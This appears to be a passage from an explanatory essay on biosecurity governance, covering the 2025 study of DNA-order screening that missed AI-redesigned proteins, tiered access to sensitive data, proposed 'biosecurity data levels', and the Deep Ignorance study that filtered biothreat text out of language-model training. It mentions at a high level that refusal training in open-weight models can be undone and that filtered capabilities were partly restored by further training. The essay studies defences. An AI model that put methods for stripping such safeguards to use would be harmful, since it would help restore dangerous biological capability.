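### Repairing the screening of DNA orders, 2025

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous. Microsoft researchers and their partners tested this software and found that it could miss some dangerous proteins that AI tools had redesigned. *Science* published their paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in October 2025.

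Researchers who found that screening software missed some redesigned proteins handled the problem much as computer security researchers handle a flaw. They told the software's makers first, helped them improve it, and published after the makers had released better versions. The improved software catches far more of the redesigned proteins, though not all of them. The public paper describes the problem and the repair, while a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds the sensitive data and code. It checks who is asking for access and why, and controls the more hazardous material more strictly.

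This worked because a fix existed and only a few organisations had to install it. The fix doesn't help if a company doesn't screen its orders. Somebody also has to vet applicants for as long as the details remain sensitive, and a legitimate scientist without a well-known employer may struggle to pass.

Arnon had much the same aim, but his case went badly. He announced the danger publicly while withholding the information needed to check it from almost everyone. The Microsoft team gave the details to the people who could act on them and waited for the fix before telling everyone else.

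### Restricting data and filtering what AI models learn

Some scientists want similar controls on the biological data used to train AI models. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a 2026 article in *Science*, proposes "biosecurity data levels", modelled on the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Nearly all data would stay open. The strictest controls would cover a narrow class of new data that could teach a model what makes a virus more dangerous to people. The proposal focuses on new data because nobody can withdraw data that is already public.

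An AI developer can also leave hazardous material out of a model's training, even if others already have it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on questions about such threats and about as well on everything else. The filtering also held up against attempts to put the knowledge back, including further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of the missing kind of text. Open-weight models need this protection most, because users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

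However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information when a user supplied it, for example from a search engine. Filtering therefore protects best against knowledge that is hard to find, and does little when the papers are online and the user knows which ones to look for. The models were also small by current standards, and a more capable one might infer some of what its developers left out of the training data.

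Results for specialised biological models are less encouraging. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data, and the model performed poorly on them. Other researchers later restored some of this ability with further training on public data. Restricting access to that data would have made this harder, so filtering training data and restricting access to it work better together than either does alone.

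Both measures hinder defenders. A model trained without data on dangerous viruses is less useful to someone designing a vaccine against one. Restricting access to data would slow legitimate scientists, especially in poorer countries, where laboratories have fewer staff to handle applications. Shevlane and Dafoe note that open research lets people see what AI laboratories are doing and hold them to account. If a developer keeps its training data secret, outsiders cannot check its claim to have removed the hazardous part.

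Somebody also has to decide what counts as hazardous. During the type H dispute, Arturo Casadevall, a journal editor who sat on the government's biosecurity board, said journals were making these decisions case by case and lacked the expertise. He and several other editors wanted a national board to review such papers, but he admitted that nobody had worked out how scientists with a good reason to see a restricted result would get it. Any system of data levels would face the same problem. Under Keim's expiry date, someone would at least have to justify each restriction again, although it might be right to renew a restriction on data about a contagious virus with no vaccine.
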